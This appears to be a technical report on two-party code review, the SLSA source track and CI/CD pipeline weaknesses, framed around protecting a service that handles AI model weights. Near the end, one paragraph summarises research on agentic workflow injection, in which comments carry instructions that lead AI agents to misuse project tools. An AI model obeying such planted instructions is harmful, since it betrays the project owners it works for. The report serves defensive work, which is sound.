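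Popov at first suspected a break-in at the server, because the usual log of pushes contained no trace of either commit. He hadn't known that the server also accepted pushes by password over a separate route. PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net incident* (2021) reproduces web server logs that show the attacker using that route, first with Lerdorf's username and later with Popov's. The passwords may have leaked from an outdated user database that protected them poorly.

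A rule requiring one approval would have blocked a direct push, but someone with the passwords to both accounts could have proposed the change from one and approved it from the other. PHP therefore needed a stronger login as well as an approval rule.

The PHP project moved to GitHub, where members had to use two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. However, *Changes to Git commit workflow* (Popov, 2021) told developers to push directly to GitHub and did not mention required approvals. The move made accounts harder to steal but apparently still let one developer change the source alone.

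### Linux: flawed patches sent to reviewers

The attackers who compromised SolarWinds, Codecov and PHP never had to convince a reviewer. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, researchers at the University of Minnesota, tried to convince reviewers. In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, they studied what they called hypocrite commits, small patches that fix a minor problem while creating a serious one.

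The researchers chose a type of flaw called use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Such a flaw needs several conditions at once. They looked for places in the Linux kernel where some of these conditions were already present, and wrote patches of fewer than five lines to add the rest. In August 2020 they emailed the patches to kernel maintainers under false names. If a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers planned to reveal the flaw immediately and send a correct version.

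The paper describes three flawed patches and presents the experiment as proof that the method is practical. The kernel community's investigation came to a different conclusion. Mason, Rostedt and colleagues (2021), in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, traced four patches from the study:

- A maintainer accepted one, but it was valid. The researchers had misunderstood the code and failed to create a flaw.
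- Maintainers quickly rejected another, which copied an earlier bad patch.
- Reviewers found the remaining two incorrect and explained how to fix them.

A fifth patch used one of the false names, but the researchers said that this was an accident and that the patch was a genuine fix. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) accepted this account. That account is also the better documented one, because the emails are public. The older SLSA text was therefore probably wrong that review missed some of the flaws.

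Three flawed patches are far too few to measure how well review works. If reviewers caught only half of such patches, they would still catch all three one time in eight. The patches also came from strangers, and maintainers may check strangers' patches more carefully than those of a colleague like Ana.

### The dispute over consent

Sarah Jamie Lewis and other researchers complained to the organizers of the conference that had accepted the paper. In their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, they objected that the study had experimented on developers without any sign of their consent. Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*, replied that they had studied a process, not people. They admitted wasting maintainers' time and said they had not sought ethics approval at the start. The university's ethics board later ruled that the work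 was exempt.

Some readers thought the objections were overblown. One, commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), compared the study to the fake phishing emails that employers send to test their staff. Another replied that someone senior approves those tests and that employees usually agree to them as a condition of their job. This is a good reply, because one kernel reviewer had spent time teaching what seemed to be a beginner, and nobody responsible for the kernel had agreed to spend volunteers' time this way.

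Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper on April 26, writing that they should have involved the community's leaders beforehand. An AI developer could run the same test on its own reviewers if its management agreed and someone was ready to block the merge.

### What the audit found

In April 2021, other researchers in the group submitted a batch of poor patches to the kernel. The university said the patches were honest work, but the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman suspected another experiment. He asked colleagues to reject all patches from the university and to review all its earlier contributions again.

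The community rechecked 435 commits and found 349 of them correct. It listed 39 for removal or repair, including the valid patch sent under a false name. Another 25 had been wrong when maintainers accepted them, but other developers had since fixed them, and one more incorrect commit was removed at its author's request. The rest were obsolete or older than the research group. About one commit in seven had therefore contained a mistake when it passed review. More than 80 developers helped recheck the commits. Tom's Hardware's *Linux 5.13 Release Candidate 3 Fixes 37 Patches From Banned University* reported that Kroah-Hartman reversed 37 patches in a test version of Linux 5.13.

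The audit is better evidence of the limits of review than the experiment that prompted it. It covers hundreds of patches, and the maintainers had strong reason to look for faults in them. But the patches came from one group, largely from projects that used tools to find bugs, so the error rate may not apply to other contributors. Many of the mistakes may also have had no effect on security.

The withdrawn paper's ethical problems don't invalidate another of its measurements. Wu and Lu calculated the share of use-after-free flaws that reviewers had caught in patches from 2015 to 2020. It was 57% in a baseline group, but only 19% where the flaw involved parts of the program running at the same time. Wu and Lu call these upper bounds, because some flaws that passed review are still undiscovered. The figures could also be too low, if reviewers stopped other flaws in discussions that the search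 missed. Either way, a required approval is much weaker protection against a subtle flaw than against an obvious eleven-line backdoor. Automated tests and reviewers who know the code can help catch subtle flaws.

### From reading source to tracing artifacts

SolarWinds and Codecov both needed a way to establish that the file customers ran came from the source that developers had reviewed. Better reviewers would not have helped either company. Attackers have a reason to prefer targeting the steps between the reviewed source and the delivered file. Ladisa and colleagues explain that malicious code is usually harder to detect in a finished package than in source, although malicious code in the source reaches everyone, including people who compile the program themselves.

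A US executive order in May 2021 made software supply chain security a federal priority, and Google announced SLSA the next month. Codecov's post-mortem listed signing and distribution among its most important lessons and described Sigstore as a promising tool. In 2024, the XZ backdoor again relied on a release file that differed from the public repository.

None of the four cases depended on run-time settings or on someone loosening a rule, which may partly explain why the industry first focused on builds and provenance. The table compares the cases with the four conditions for full two-party review.

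| Case | Someone else approved every change | A builder no one person can alter made the artifact from that source | Settings went through review | Changes to the rules went through review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Not the weak point, since the repository stayed clean | Failed, because malware swapped a file during the build | Not involved | Not involved |
| Codecov | Not the weak point, since the source on GitHub stayed clean | Failed, because the attacker replaced the script after release | Not involved | Not involved |
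| PHP | Failed, because one account could push directly | Not reached, since no release contained the code | Not involved | Not involved |
| Linux experiment | Held, because maintainers rejected all three flawed patches | Not reached | Not involved | Not involved |

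## Two-party review in the SLSA framework, 2021 to 2026

The first version of SLSA, published in June 2021, covered both the lack of an approval rule, as at PHP, and the lack of a safe build server, as at SolarWinds. It used one scale of four levels and required two-party review at the highest. The project dropped the review requirement in 2023 and restored it in November 2025 as the highest level of a separate scale for source code.

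### Why the requirement left and returned

In version 0.1 of SLSA, Level 1 required an automated build that produces provenance. Level 2 added version control and a hosted build service that authenticates the provenance, and Level 3 added stronger protection against tampering. Level 4 required two people to agree to every change. It also required a hermetic build, which declares all its inputs in advance and runs without network access, so it can't fetch anything that the provenance omits. Version 0.1 was an alpha draft, and according to the draft, reaching the ideal state could take years.

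To claim a level, a project had to meet that level's requirements for source, build, provenance and the security of the underlying systems. If the company with 200 engineers had enforced strict review but still built its software on a workstation, it could not have risen above Level 1, and its score would not have reflected the review. SLSA (2023) called this arrangement cumbersome when it published a draft of version 1.0 that February. The draft split the requirements into tracks, which are separate scales for different parts of the process.

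Only the build track was ready when SLSA version 1.0 came out on April 19, 2023 (Linux Foundation, *OpenSSF Announces SLSA Version 1.0 Release*, 2023). The SLSA project said that the source requirements and hermetic builds would likely need incompatible changes later, and that waiting for them would have delayed the release. It described version 1.0 as "more stable and better defined than v0.1, but less ambitious".

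Neither reason implies that review doesn't work. Version 1.0 still described source integrity in terms of approval by two authorized people. But for about two years and seven months, software could reach the highest level of the stable specification even if only one person had seen the code. Version 1.1 didn't change this, and its *Future directions* said only that two-person review "may or may not" become part of a source track.

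SLSA (2025) announced version 1.2, which includes the source track, in November 2025. SLSA's *What's new* lists no changes between the last draft and the final text. Hermetic builds have not returned, and the later edition of SLSA's *Future directions* mentions them only as a possible part of a fourth build level.

### The four source levels

| Source level | What it requires | What a user of the code can learn |
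|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the source in a version control system | Which exact revision they have |
| 2 | Preserve each branch's history, stop people from moving tags, and sign a record of how each revision came about | Who changed the branch, and when |
| 3 | Enforce the organization's own rules on chosen branches and provide evidence of this | Which rules applied to the revision |
| 4 | Require two trusted persons to agree to every change on protected branches | Whether the host enforced two-party review |

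Level 3 is easy to overrate. The organization chooses the rules, so a company that requires passing tests but no review can reach it.

Level 2 of SLSA is meant for organizations of any size. From that level up, an organization may erase history only for legal or privacy reasons, and SLSA recommends that both an administrator and another trusted person take part in the erasure. Some projects can't reach Level 4 however careful they are. Version 0.1 gave the example of a project whose only trusted person was Mark Lodato, so nobody else could provide the second agreement.

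### What Level 4 requires

Level 4 requires two different trusted persons, both human, to be involved in a change, either as uploader and reviewer or as two reviewers. If Ana and Ben are trusted persons and Ana uploads a change to the weight-loading service, Ben's approval is enough. If the uploader is an outside contractor who isn't a trusted person, or a coding agent, which can't be one because it isn't human, Ana and Ben must both approve.

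GitHub's basic rule of one approval doesn't distinguish between trusted and untrusted authors, so an outside contractor's change could merge with the approval of only one trusted person. A company that accepts outside contributions would need to require two approvals on the branch that receives them.

The two people must approve the final revision, which is difficult on a busy branch. If a team merges 60 changes an hour, main stays the same for only about a minute, which is too short to review each new combination. Large teams therefore collect approved changes on a temporary branch and merge them together, so nobody has reviewed the resulting revision as a whole. The working draft of the next version of SLSA allows this if the host attests that the result contains exactly the approved changes, applied in order.

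An approval is valid only in its context, usually one branch of one repository. Suppose Ana copies the service's repository, gets a friend outside the company to approve a change in the copy, and then proposes that change to the original. The change needs a new review because the company never authorized the friend. Code from an experimental branch also needs another review before it enters main. SLSA makes an exception for well-understood automatic merges, such as creating a release branch.

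The host must show reviewers clearly what accepting a change would produce. For text files, it must show the differences between revisions. For other files, SLSA only recommends a readable display. The working draft gives the example of a picture altered to include a malicious message. A reviewer can't judge that change from the changed bytes alone, so the host should show the picture and its embedded data. SLSA also recommends that reviews cover security, but a host can't verify that a reviewer considered security before approving.

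The 2021 clause was stricter than version 1.2 in two respects. It required strong authentication of both people, such as with a hardware security key, and it required the platform to detect when one person was using two identities. Version 1.2 requires hosts to authenticate people but leaves phishing-resistant logins for future consideration. It also makes the organization responsible for finding people who control two accounts. That is realistic, but Level 4 now gives less assurance against an attacker who has stolen two people's passwords.

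### The exception for trusted robots

Level 4 lets an organization permanently exempt trusted robots from two-party review. SLSA defines these as robots that act in explicitly defined contexts and that no one person can influence. Its examples are Dependabot, which updates a project's external packages, and programs that move code between repositories.

The working draft suggests a way to test whether a robot should be trusted this way. Its questions for people assessing a code host give the example of a robot whose program is built at Level 3 from Level 4 source, so changing the robot's code would take two people.

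To reach Level 4, the company would have to remove its 12 administrators from the bypass list. It could keep the 5 exempt tokens only if each belonged to a robot that met the definition. A token that 30 engineers can read would not qualify, because any of them could act as the robot.

Even a robot that nobody can tamper with may bring in harmful code. Dependabot, for example, could work exactly as intended and merge a library update written by a single stranger. The definition restricts who can control the robot but not who can write the code it imports. For a service that can read model weights, two people should therefore decide whether to merge the robot's changes.

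### What happens when a control lapses

In SLSA, a control has continuity if it has been used without interruption, and any lapse restarts the record. For example, if a company turns on two-party review after revision 100, it would create a lapse if an administrator later turned review off to push one urgent fix.

| Revisions on main | Two-party review | Can the revision meet Level 4? |
|---|---|---|
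| Up to 100 | Off | No |
| 101 to 139 | On | Yes |
| 140 | Off | No |
| 141 onward | On | Yes, with a new starting revision |

This makes it harder to hide that someone removed a rule, pushed a change and restored the rule. As long as the host reports accurately, the record will show a restart at revision 141.

However, revision 141 still contains the unreviewed line from revision 140, as well as everything written before revision 101. A Level 4 revision can therefore include code that two people never reviewed. SLSA nevertheless describes the published result as covering every change in the revision's history, which is hard to reconcile with a record that starts partway through. SLSA lists adding the length of continuity to the result as a future idea.

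Until then, a company should find out when the current record began. Before starting the record for its weight-loading service, it should have two people review the existing code. Two people should also review any change that entered during a lapse.

### One revision from merge to build

Suppose the company's host supports Level 4, and Ben approves Ana's change to the backup destination. The evidence would then pass through these steps:

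1. The host merges the change and creates a new revision on main.
2. At the same time, it signs source provenance. This records who took part, when the branch changed and which rules the host enforced.
3. The part of the host that SLSA calls the verifier compares this record with the requirements and signs a summary attestation, which states the revision's source level.
4. The build machine downloads the revision and the summary, and checks them against the company's expectations.
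5. If everything matches, it builds the program. Otherwise it refuses.

SLSA lets each host choose its own format for source provenance, because GitHub and Gerrit, for example, record reviews differently. The summary has a common format, so the build machine doesn't need to understand every host's records. It should check at least the following:

| What the build machine checks | What it guards against |
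|---|---|
| The signature and the verifier's identity | A summary from a host that the company doesn't trust |
| The revision's hash | A genuine summary for different code |
| The repository | A reviewed revision from an attacker's repository |
| The branch | Code from an experimental branch |
| The result, which must be "passed" | A revision that failed the host's check |
| The source level | A revision made under weaker rules |

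The company also decides how far to trust each host. It might accept Level 4 statements from its own host but treat another host's Level 3 statements as Level 2. Changes to the list of expectations should also require two people, because otherwise one engineer could add an unprotected repository to the list and the build machine would accept unreviewed code from it.

According to SLSA, "attestations don't do anything unless somebody inspects them". Version 0.1 explained how to produce provenance but not how to check it. Version 1.0 added an explanation of how to check it for builds. For source, SLSA says that at least one system should check the summary. That system could be the builder, a package registry, the user's own computer or a monitoring service. Checking before the build suits the weight-loading service, because the official builder then never produces an artifact from unreviewed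 code. The deploy-time check still has to reject artifacts from other builders.

### Whether the summary can state Level 4

The specification is inconsistent about whether a summary can report Source Level 4. The source track requires a summary to state the highest source level a revision meets, but its list of permitted values stops at Level 3. The general description of the summary format, in the same version of SLSA, builds each value from the track's name and the level's number and gives "SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_4" as an example.

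The short list is probably an oversight, since a level that no host could report would have little use. A host can reasonably state Level 4 in the general format. But a checking program written from the source track's list might reject the value, so the company should test its own tools before relying on that value.

The working draft repeats the short list. It also defines a separate label for source that two trusted persons have reviewed, which a host could add at any source level. This would help a project that enforces review but does not meet some other requirement. Under version 1.2, an organization can already define its own label, though outsiders would need to ask what it means.

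### Who can issue the evidence

A host that enforces approvals doesn't necessarily issue Level 4 evidence. SLSA lists GitHub, GitLab and gittuf as ways to protect branches, but Level 4 also requires signed source provenance, a summary and a record of continuity. SLSA's sample settings for a verifier include slsa-source-poc, a tool that runs as a GitHub workflow and signs through Sigstore, and set its maximum trusted level to 3.

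SLSA allows the "source control system" to be a combination of services, so a company could run a separate signing program alongside its code host. That program would have to observe each merge as it happened. The company would also have to count anyone who could alter the program or use its key among the identities that can act alone.

SLSA suggests asking a host, before accepting its evidence, roughly how many administrators have privileged access, what stops them from abusing it, and how the host protects its signing keys. The host may answer these questions itself, preferably in public, or hire an outside auditor. SLSA warns that a summary gives no protection if an insider has compromised the system that issued it. In one of its examples, an employee of a hosting company sends malicious source to one customer's build system and the normal version to everyone else. An AI developer that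 runs its own code host should ask its own staff the same questions.

### Why the build track is also necessary

At Build Level 1, the build has provenance. At Level 2, the build platform generates and signs it, and at Level 3 the platform also isolates builds from each other and from the signing key. The table shows what one person could still do under each arrangement, assuming a deploy-time check compares any build provenance with the company's expectations.

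| Attempt | Source Level 4 only | Build Level 3 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push an unreviewed line to main | The host refuses | The line enters the program, with accurate provenance | The host refuses |
| Build from an unprotected branch | The program can run | The check refuses it | The check refuses it |
| Use one build to tamper with the next | The program can run | Isolation prevents it | Isolation prevents it |
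| Alter a build as the platform's administrator | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Publish a malicious version of a library that the program uses | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Choose an unreviewed start-up option | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Build Level 3 shows that the program came from a particular revision, and source Level 4 shows how that revision entered main. To connect them, the company has to check that the build provenance and the source summary contain the same revision hash.

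SLSA's draft build environment track addresses administrators who tamper with a build. The source and build tracks cover software only until the artifact is produced, so the options used to start the software need a separate control, such as Google's rule for submitted configuration. At every SLSA level, people can still collude, and reviewers can still approve changes carelessly.

Outside libraries are probably the largest gap for most companies. A SLSA level applies only to the artifact, so the weight-loading service could reach the top of both tracks while using libraries that nobody reviewed. The summary format can count dependencies by level, including indirect ones. SLSA's sample describes an artifact at Build Level 3 with 13 dependencies, 8 of which reached only Level 1 or 2, which an overall claim of "Level 3" would not show.

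The company could demand source and build attestations for every library, but most open-source projects don't yet publish them, according to the working draft. The draft adds a dependency track for this situation. Its three levels cover inventorying outside packages, controlling how they enter the company, and screening them. Following the track would give the company a record of what it imported and which checks it ran, but wouldn't show that two people had reviewed the library's code. For the few libraries that handle model weights directly, the company could copy the source into its own repository and have two engineers review each update.

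## Build pipeline weaknesses that let a change skip review, from 2021

SLSA's highest source level controls how code enters main, but a CI/CD pipeline runs code before that. When Ana opens a pull request, the pipeline runs her version of the code so that Ben has test results when he reviews it. Few engineers have credentials that can start software in production, but in many companies the same pipeline holds them because it also deploys the finished program. If Ana's unreviewed code can access those credentials, she can put it into production without merging anything.

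The company with 200 engineers counted 34 people and tokens that could each, on their own, get an unapproved change running. If jobs on any branch can use the deployment credential, the count also includes everyone who can push a branch, which brings it back to at least 200.

GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, became generally available in November 2019 and has since grown to 71 million jobs a day. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) recounts that many of the service's early defaults favored ease of use over security. Every workflow received a token that could read and write almost everything in the repository. GitHub made the default token read-only in February 2023, but only for new organizations and repositories, and older ones had to opt in.

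### Two risks on the OWASP list

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security flaws, publishes a top ten for CI/CD pipelines, and the first entry is insufficient flow control. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Insufficient Flow Control Mechanisms?* describes an attacker with access to one system in the pipeline who can push malicious code onward because no later check stops it. Required approvals and deploy-time checks are both forms of flow control.

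The list also includes poisoned pipeline execution, in which someone who can change source files, but can't log in to the build machines, gets the pipeline to run commands of their choice. They might edit the workflow file or something it runs, such as a test script, so protecting the workflow file alone is not enough. A test job has to run unreviewed code, so the company needs to limit what that job can reach. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, says a poisoned pipeline is much more dangerous if the job can reach production credentials.

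### Workflows that approve their own author's change

In 2021 Omer Gil and colleagues at the startup Cider Security found that a GitHub workflow could supply the approval a protected branch required. The Daily Swig's *Mitigations are available for yet-to-be-fixed vulnerability* explains that anyone with write access could change the permissions of a workflow's token, allowing GitHub's bot account, which used that token, to approve pull requests. GitHub counted the bot's approval even though the bot wasn't a member of the organization. One engineer could therefore write both the change and the workflow that approved it.

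GitHub treated a different account as a different person, even though the change's author controlled what that account did. All 200 engineers could have merged changes alone under the company's branch rule. Organizations that had never used Actions were also vulnerable because GitHub enabled it by default.

GitHub repaired this in stages:

1. GitHub paid Cider Security a bounty, said that a fix would take time, and let the researchers publish in October 2021, according to The Daily Swig's *Uncheck risky setting option offered*.
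2. In January 2022, GitHub added a setting that stops workflow approvals from counting. It left such approvals allowed by default, to avoid breaking existing workflows.
3. On May 3, 2022, GitHub (2022) extended the setting to cover creating pull requests as well. New repositories have started with both permissions off since then.

There is less evidence for the new default than for the rest. GitHub's May announcement doesn't mention it. A Japanese developer reports in *GitHub ActionsでのPR操作権限はデフォルトでオフになったよ* that a workflow suddenly stopped working because of it. OpenSSF rates these approvals a high-severity risk, and its undated rule still describes them as allowed by default. Administrators should check the setting, especially in organizations created before May 2022.

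Cider Security also suggested requiring two approvals. The bot can supply only one, so a person has to supply the other. The second approval is still a useful backup because the setting covers only the token that GitHub issues to each workflow. If the company stores as a secret the token of a robot account that may approve pull requests, a workflow can again approve its author's change. A workflow that holds a token on the bypass list doesn't need an approval.

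### A stranger's code with the project's secrets

Public projects accept pull requests from forks, which are copies that anyone can make. A workflow started by the ordinary "pull_request" trigger runs a fork's code with a read-only token and no secrets. That was safe, but maintainers couldn't automatically label or comment on outsiders' pull requests. In 2020 GitHub added "pull_request_target", which runs the main project's workflow with a stronger token and access to secrets.

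The new trigger is safe as long as the workflow never runs the contributor's code. Some maintainers used it for testing, so strangers' code ran with the project's credentials. GitHub's security researchers described this mistake in 2021 and called it a "pwn request". *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) notes that the unsafe workflow differs from the safe one by only one line, and that careful maintainers have made the mistake.

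Workflows that start when someone comments on a pull request carry the same risk. They can also be unsafe even if they never run the contributor's files, because a workflow that pastes a comment, title or branch name into a command may cause the machine to run part of that text as another command. The fix is to pass such text only as data.

In April 2021, GitHub (2021) began requiring a maintainer to approve workflow runs for some outside contributors. Each approval covers only the current commit, which prevents a contributor from swapping the code afterwards. But runs started by "pull_request_target" don't wait for this approval.

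GitHub set December 2, 2026 as the date for blocking "pull_request_target" by default in public repositories, a month later than first planned. It announced two-hour trial blocks on November 9 and 16 so maintainers could find the workflows that would fail. Administrators can still allow the trigger for particular workflows. According to GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), private and internal repositories are exempt, so an AI developer with a private codebase has to set its own policy.

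### Workflow files on unprotected branches

For code in a private repository, the more likely attacker is an employee or someone using an employee's account. Employees can usually push branches to the repository itself, so forks matter less. Even the safe trigger normally gives secrets to jobs from those branches.

When someone pushes to a branch, GitHub generally runs the version of the workflow file on that branch. Suppose the deployment workflow has a condition that limits it to main. Ana can delete the condition on her own branch, and the job may then run with the deployment credential before anyone reviews her edit. A code-owner rule for the workflow directory would keep her edit out of main, but the job would already have finished.

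The company should keep the condition where it stores the credential, not in a file that Ana can edit. In its March 2026 roadmap, GitHub (2026) proposed binding secrets to particular branches, environments or workflows, so that a modified workflow wouldn't receive them. It also planned to stop letting everyone with write access manage secrets.

In the roadmap, GitHub also announced central rules on who may start workflows and which events may trigger them. For example, a company could let only maintainers start a deployment by hand. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*, describes this as separating write access from the ability to run Actions. GitHub has since made the rules generally available, and administrators can record what a rule would block before enforcing it. The rules reduce the number of people who can start a sensitive job, but anyone still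 allowed to start the job can misuse it if it accepts any branch.

### Caches and machines shared between jobs

Pipelines save downloaded libraries and partly built files in a cache so that later jobs finish sooner. According to Houwing, the researcher Adnan Khan demonstrated in 2024 that a job can plant malicious files in the GitHub Actions cache without secrets or write permission. A release workflow might then restore those files and build them into the product. Attackers used this method against the Ultralytics computer vision library in December 2024.

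Even if a release job starts from the reviewed revision on main and its provenance names that revision, a cache can put a file from an unreviewed job into the program. Release builds for a service that can read model weights should therefore start without a cache. They will take longer, but a company builds releases far less often than it runs tests. Where a cache is necessary, GitHub's "cache-mode" feature lets an administrator give each workflow or job only the cache access it needs.

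Machines can also carry data from one job to the next. Many companies run pipeline jobs on their own hardware, and AI developers have added reason to because their tests may need specialized chips. If a machine stays on after a test job, unreviewed code can leave a program running that alters the next build. The remedy is the same as for SolarWinds' build server, a fresh machine each time. The company should also keep test machines on a network separate from the weight storage, because unreviewed code on a fresh machine could still connect to that storage while the test runs.

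### Steps that someone else can change

Workflows often use actions, which are steps published by other people. A workflow usually refers to an action by a tag such as v4, which the action's owner can move to different code. The workflow can therefore run new code even after two engineers at the company have reviewed the workflow itself. In March 2025, attackers moved the tags of an action called tj-actions/changed-files to malicious code, and the workflows that used those tags ran it.

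Naming the action by its full commit hash prevents this. Since 2021, GitHub has accepted only full-length hashes. *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks* (Schütze, 2026) explains why a version number gives weaker protection, even for ordinary packages. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, lets publishers add files to a release for up to 14 days. A hash lets the installer check the file before running anything, which would help even if someone broke into PyPI.

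A hash fixes the contents of an action but doesn't identify its author. Forks on GitHub share storage with the original project, so a commit that exists only in a stranger's fork can appear to belong to the original. The security company Chainguard demonstrated such "impostor commits" in 2023. Attackers who hijacked Trivy, a security scanner, used one in March 2026 to imitate GitHub's official checkout action, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026). The article advertises a Chainguard webinar, so its publisher has a reason to stress the weaknesses of pinning, but its technical points are sound. According to the article, an action with a fixed hash may also download other software when it runs.

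An action can use other actions, and pinning it to a hash in the company's workflow doesn't pin the ones it references by tag. GitHub's workflow lockfiles address this by listing the exact commit for every action in a workflow, including nested ones. GitHub (2026) released a preview on October 14 and explained that the pipeline runs the recorded commits even if a tag moves. The feature became generally available two weeks later, and GitHub (2026) gave administrators a policy that can require it.

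| Problem | Hash in the workflow | Lockfile |
|---|---|---|
| The owner moves a tag | Prevented | Prevented |
| A nested action uses a tag | Remains | Prevented |
| The commit exists only in a fork | Remains | Prevented, because the commit must be on a branch of the source repository |
| The action downloads software when it runs | Remains | Remains |
| The action was malicious when the company chose it | Remains | Remains |

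An update to the lockfile arrives as a pull request, so a second person can review it, but the diff shows little more than one hash replacing another. To judge the update, someone has to open the action's own repository and read what changed. Dependabot can update the lockfile automatically, which makes it easy to approve a new version that nobody at the company has read. For actions that run near a deployment credential, it would be safer to copy the code into a company repository or write the step in-house.

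Companies can also limit the damage an action can do. GitHub sets a workflow token's permissions for a whole job, so an action that only formats a report may get the same permissions as the step that publishes a release. *Granite* (2025) presents a tool that enforces separate permissions for each step. Without such a tool, a company can run outside actions in a separate job from the one that deploys.

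### Short-lived credentials and deployment approvals

Many pipelines deploy with a password or key that someone stored years ago. If a job on any branch can read it, an engineer can copy it and use it from another computer. Moving it to a safer setting later doesn't stop anyone who already has a copy unless the company also replaces it.

OpenID Connect, which GitHub Actions has supported for cloud deployments since 2021, avoids the need for the stored key. GitHub gives the job a signed statement of its repository, branch and workflow. The cloud provider checks the statement against the company's policy and issues a credential that expires soon, so a thief has only a short time to use a stolen copy. But if the policy checks only the repository, a job on Ana's working branch can get the same credential as one on main.

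Package registries offer a similar arrangement called trusted publishing, which lets a named workflow publish releases without a stored token. PyPI and npm, the JavaScript package registry, both support it. GitHub owns npm, and *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) presents a series of changes to both services as ways to disrupt attacks and limit their effects.

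Trusted publishing shows which pipeline published a package, but not that anyone reviewed its code. On PyPI, maintainers specify the repository and workflow file, and may also specify a deployment environment. If they leave out the environment, someone who can edit the workflow file on an unprotected branch may be able to publish from there. In April 2026 an attacker got a release tag into the elementary-data project, and the project's own pipeline published the malicious version.

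A GitHub environment is a named deployment target with its own secrets and rules. A company can restrict it to the main branch and require a person to approve each job before the job gets the secrets. Another option prevents whoever started a deployment from approving it. Without that option, the same engineer may start and approve a deployment. *Hardening GitHub Actions Against Insider Threats* (Zanki, 2026) also covers release approvals, along with trusted publishing and revocation, which lets a company quickly cancel credentials once it suspects theft.

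### How common the weaknesses are

Projects often keep a separate branch for each released version, with its own copy of the workflow file, so a security fix can miss the older branches. In the newest large study of this problem, *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) scanned 1.9 million workflow changes in 24,238 public projects and found 69,865 that removed a security weakness. They then checked whether the same weakness remained on the projects' release branches.

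Of 474,490 release branches, 47.3% still had the vulnerability. Excluding branches that lacked the workflow file, the share was 74.0%. Deliberate repairs came a median of 243 days after the fix on the default branch. The share was lower when counted by project, with 29.6% having at least one vulnerable branch, but some projects had thousands.

Many of these branches were still in use: in a sample of 600 release branches, 53.7% of the vulnerable ones had received a commit in the previous two years. The results come from one scanner, but two of the researchers checked it by hand on 200 files and found 96.8% of its warnings correct. A weakness on an old branch is dangerous only if someone can still start the workflow there and the job can access something valuable, which can't be determined by scanning the file.

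Ma and colleagues built a tool that adapts a fix to older branches. Its repairs passed automated checks for 67.9% of 12,000 files, compared with 49.5% for the better of two language models that rewrote the whole file. Such a tool would save work, but a company can protect a deployment credential more simply by binding it to the main branch. A job on a forgotten branch then can't use the credential, whatever the old workflow file contains.

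*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (May 2026) examined workflows that run AI agents, for example to sort bug reports or review pull requests. An outsider can write instructions in a comment that the workflow passes to the agent, and the agent may follow them using the project's tools. A detection tool flagged 519 possible flaws in 13,392 workflows, and the researchers confirmed 496 as exploitable. At most one workflow in 27 therefore had a confirmed flaw, though the tool may have missed others. Passing the comment as data works for ordinary commands, but it doesn't reliably protect an agent because a language model reads instructions and data in the same text. It is safer to give an agent that reads outsiders' text no secrets or write access.

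A clean scan from one tool is weak evidence that a workflow is safe. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) compared nine scanners across ten types of weakness and found major gaps in what they reported. The scanners analyze workflows in fundamentally different ways, so running two would probably find more weaknesses than running either alone.

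Few projects had adopted hashes by 2025. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) examined 382 workflows and found that only 6.3% named any action by its hash, while 93.7% used at least one tag. The share with a hash was 15.8% for Java and 2.7% for Python, the dominant language in machine learning. The sample is small and predates lockfiles, which may make fixed versions more common.

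### A reference design

A safer pipeline for the weight-loading service would split the work into three jobs, so that no job has both unreviewed code and a valuable credential.

| Job | Code it runs | Credentials | Machine and cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a pull request | Unreviewed code | A token that can only read this repository | Fresh machine with no connection to production, and a cache that release jobs never read |
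| Build a release | A reviewed revision on main, with locked actions | Permission to store the artifact | Fresh machine and no cache |
| Deploy | The deployment workflow on main, and none of the service's own code | A short-lived credential for this service | Fresh machine and no cache |

The build platform keeps the signing key away from the build job, as SLSA Build Level 3 requires. The security team owns the workflow files and the lockfile, and automation can't approve changes to either.

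A deployment would then go as follows:

1. Cleo starts the deployment workflow for one revision on main.
2. GitHub checks that the job comes from main and holds it until someone approves.
3. Ben compares the revision and the artifact's hash with the release he expects, then approves. Cleo can't approve because she started the job.
4. The cloud provider checks the job's repository, branch, workflow and environment, and issues a credential that expires after 15 minutes.
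5. The job deploys the artifact by its hash. The deploy-time check confirms that the official builder made it from main.

The credential lets the deployment job replace the service but not read the weights. If the job could also read the weights, someone who took it over could copy them without changing the service.

Ben's second approval takes time, and a strict rule on main already covers much of what it protects against. It helps most when someone tries to deploy an old revision that passed review but is now known to have a flaw. A team that deploys 20 times a day may start approving without looking. It could let new revisions deploy automatically and require a person's approval only for older revisions and changes to the deployment settings.

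Any of the company's 12 repository administrators could remove the approval requirement from the environment, although the cloud provider would still refuse a job from another branch. Anyone who can edit the cloud provider's policy could remove the branch restriction. The company should therefore keep the policy in a repository with two-party review and let only a pipeline of the same design apply it. It will probably also keep an emergency account that can edit the policy directly, and should split access to that account between two people.

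## Attacks through trusted maintainers, stolen accounts and shared build steps, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, attackers exploited most of the weaknesses that the reference design is meant to close, and they rarely had to persuade a reviewer. One attacker contributed to a compression library for more than two years before adding a backdoor. Others used stolen tokens to publish packages, move tags or add workflows. Requiring a second person to approve the change would have stopped some of these attacks, but many would have succeeded even with an approval rule on the main branch.

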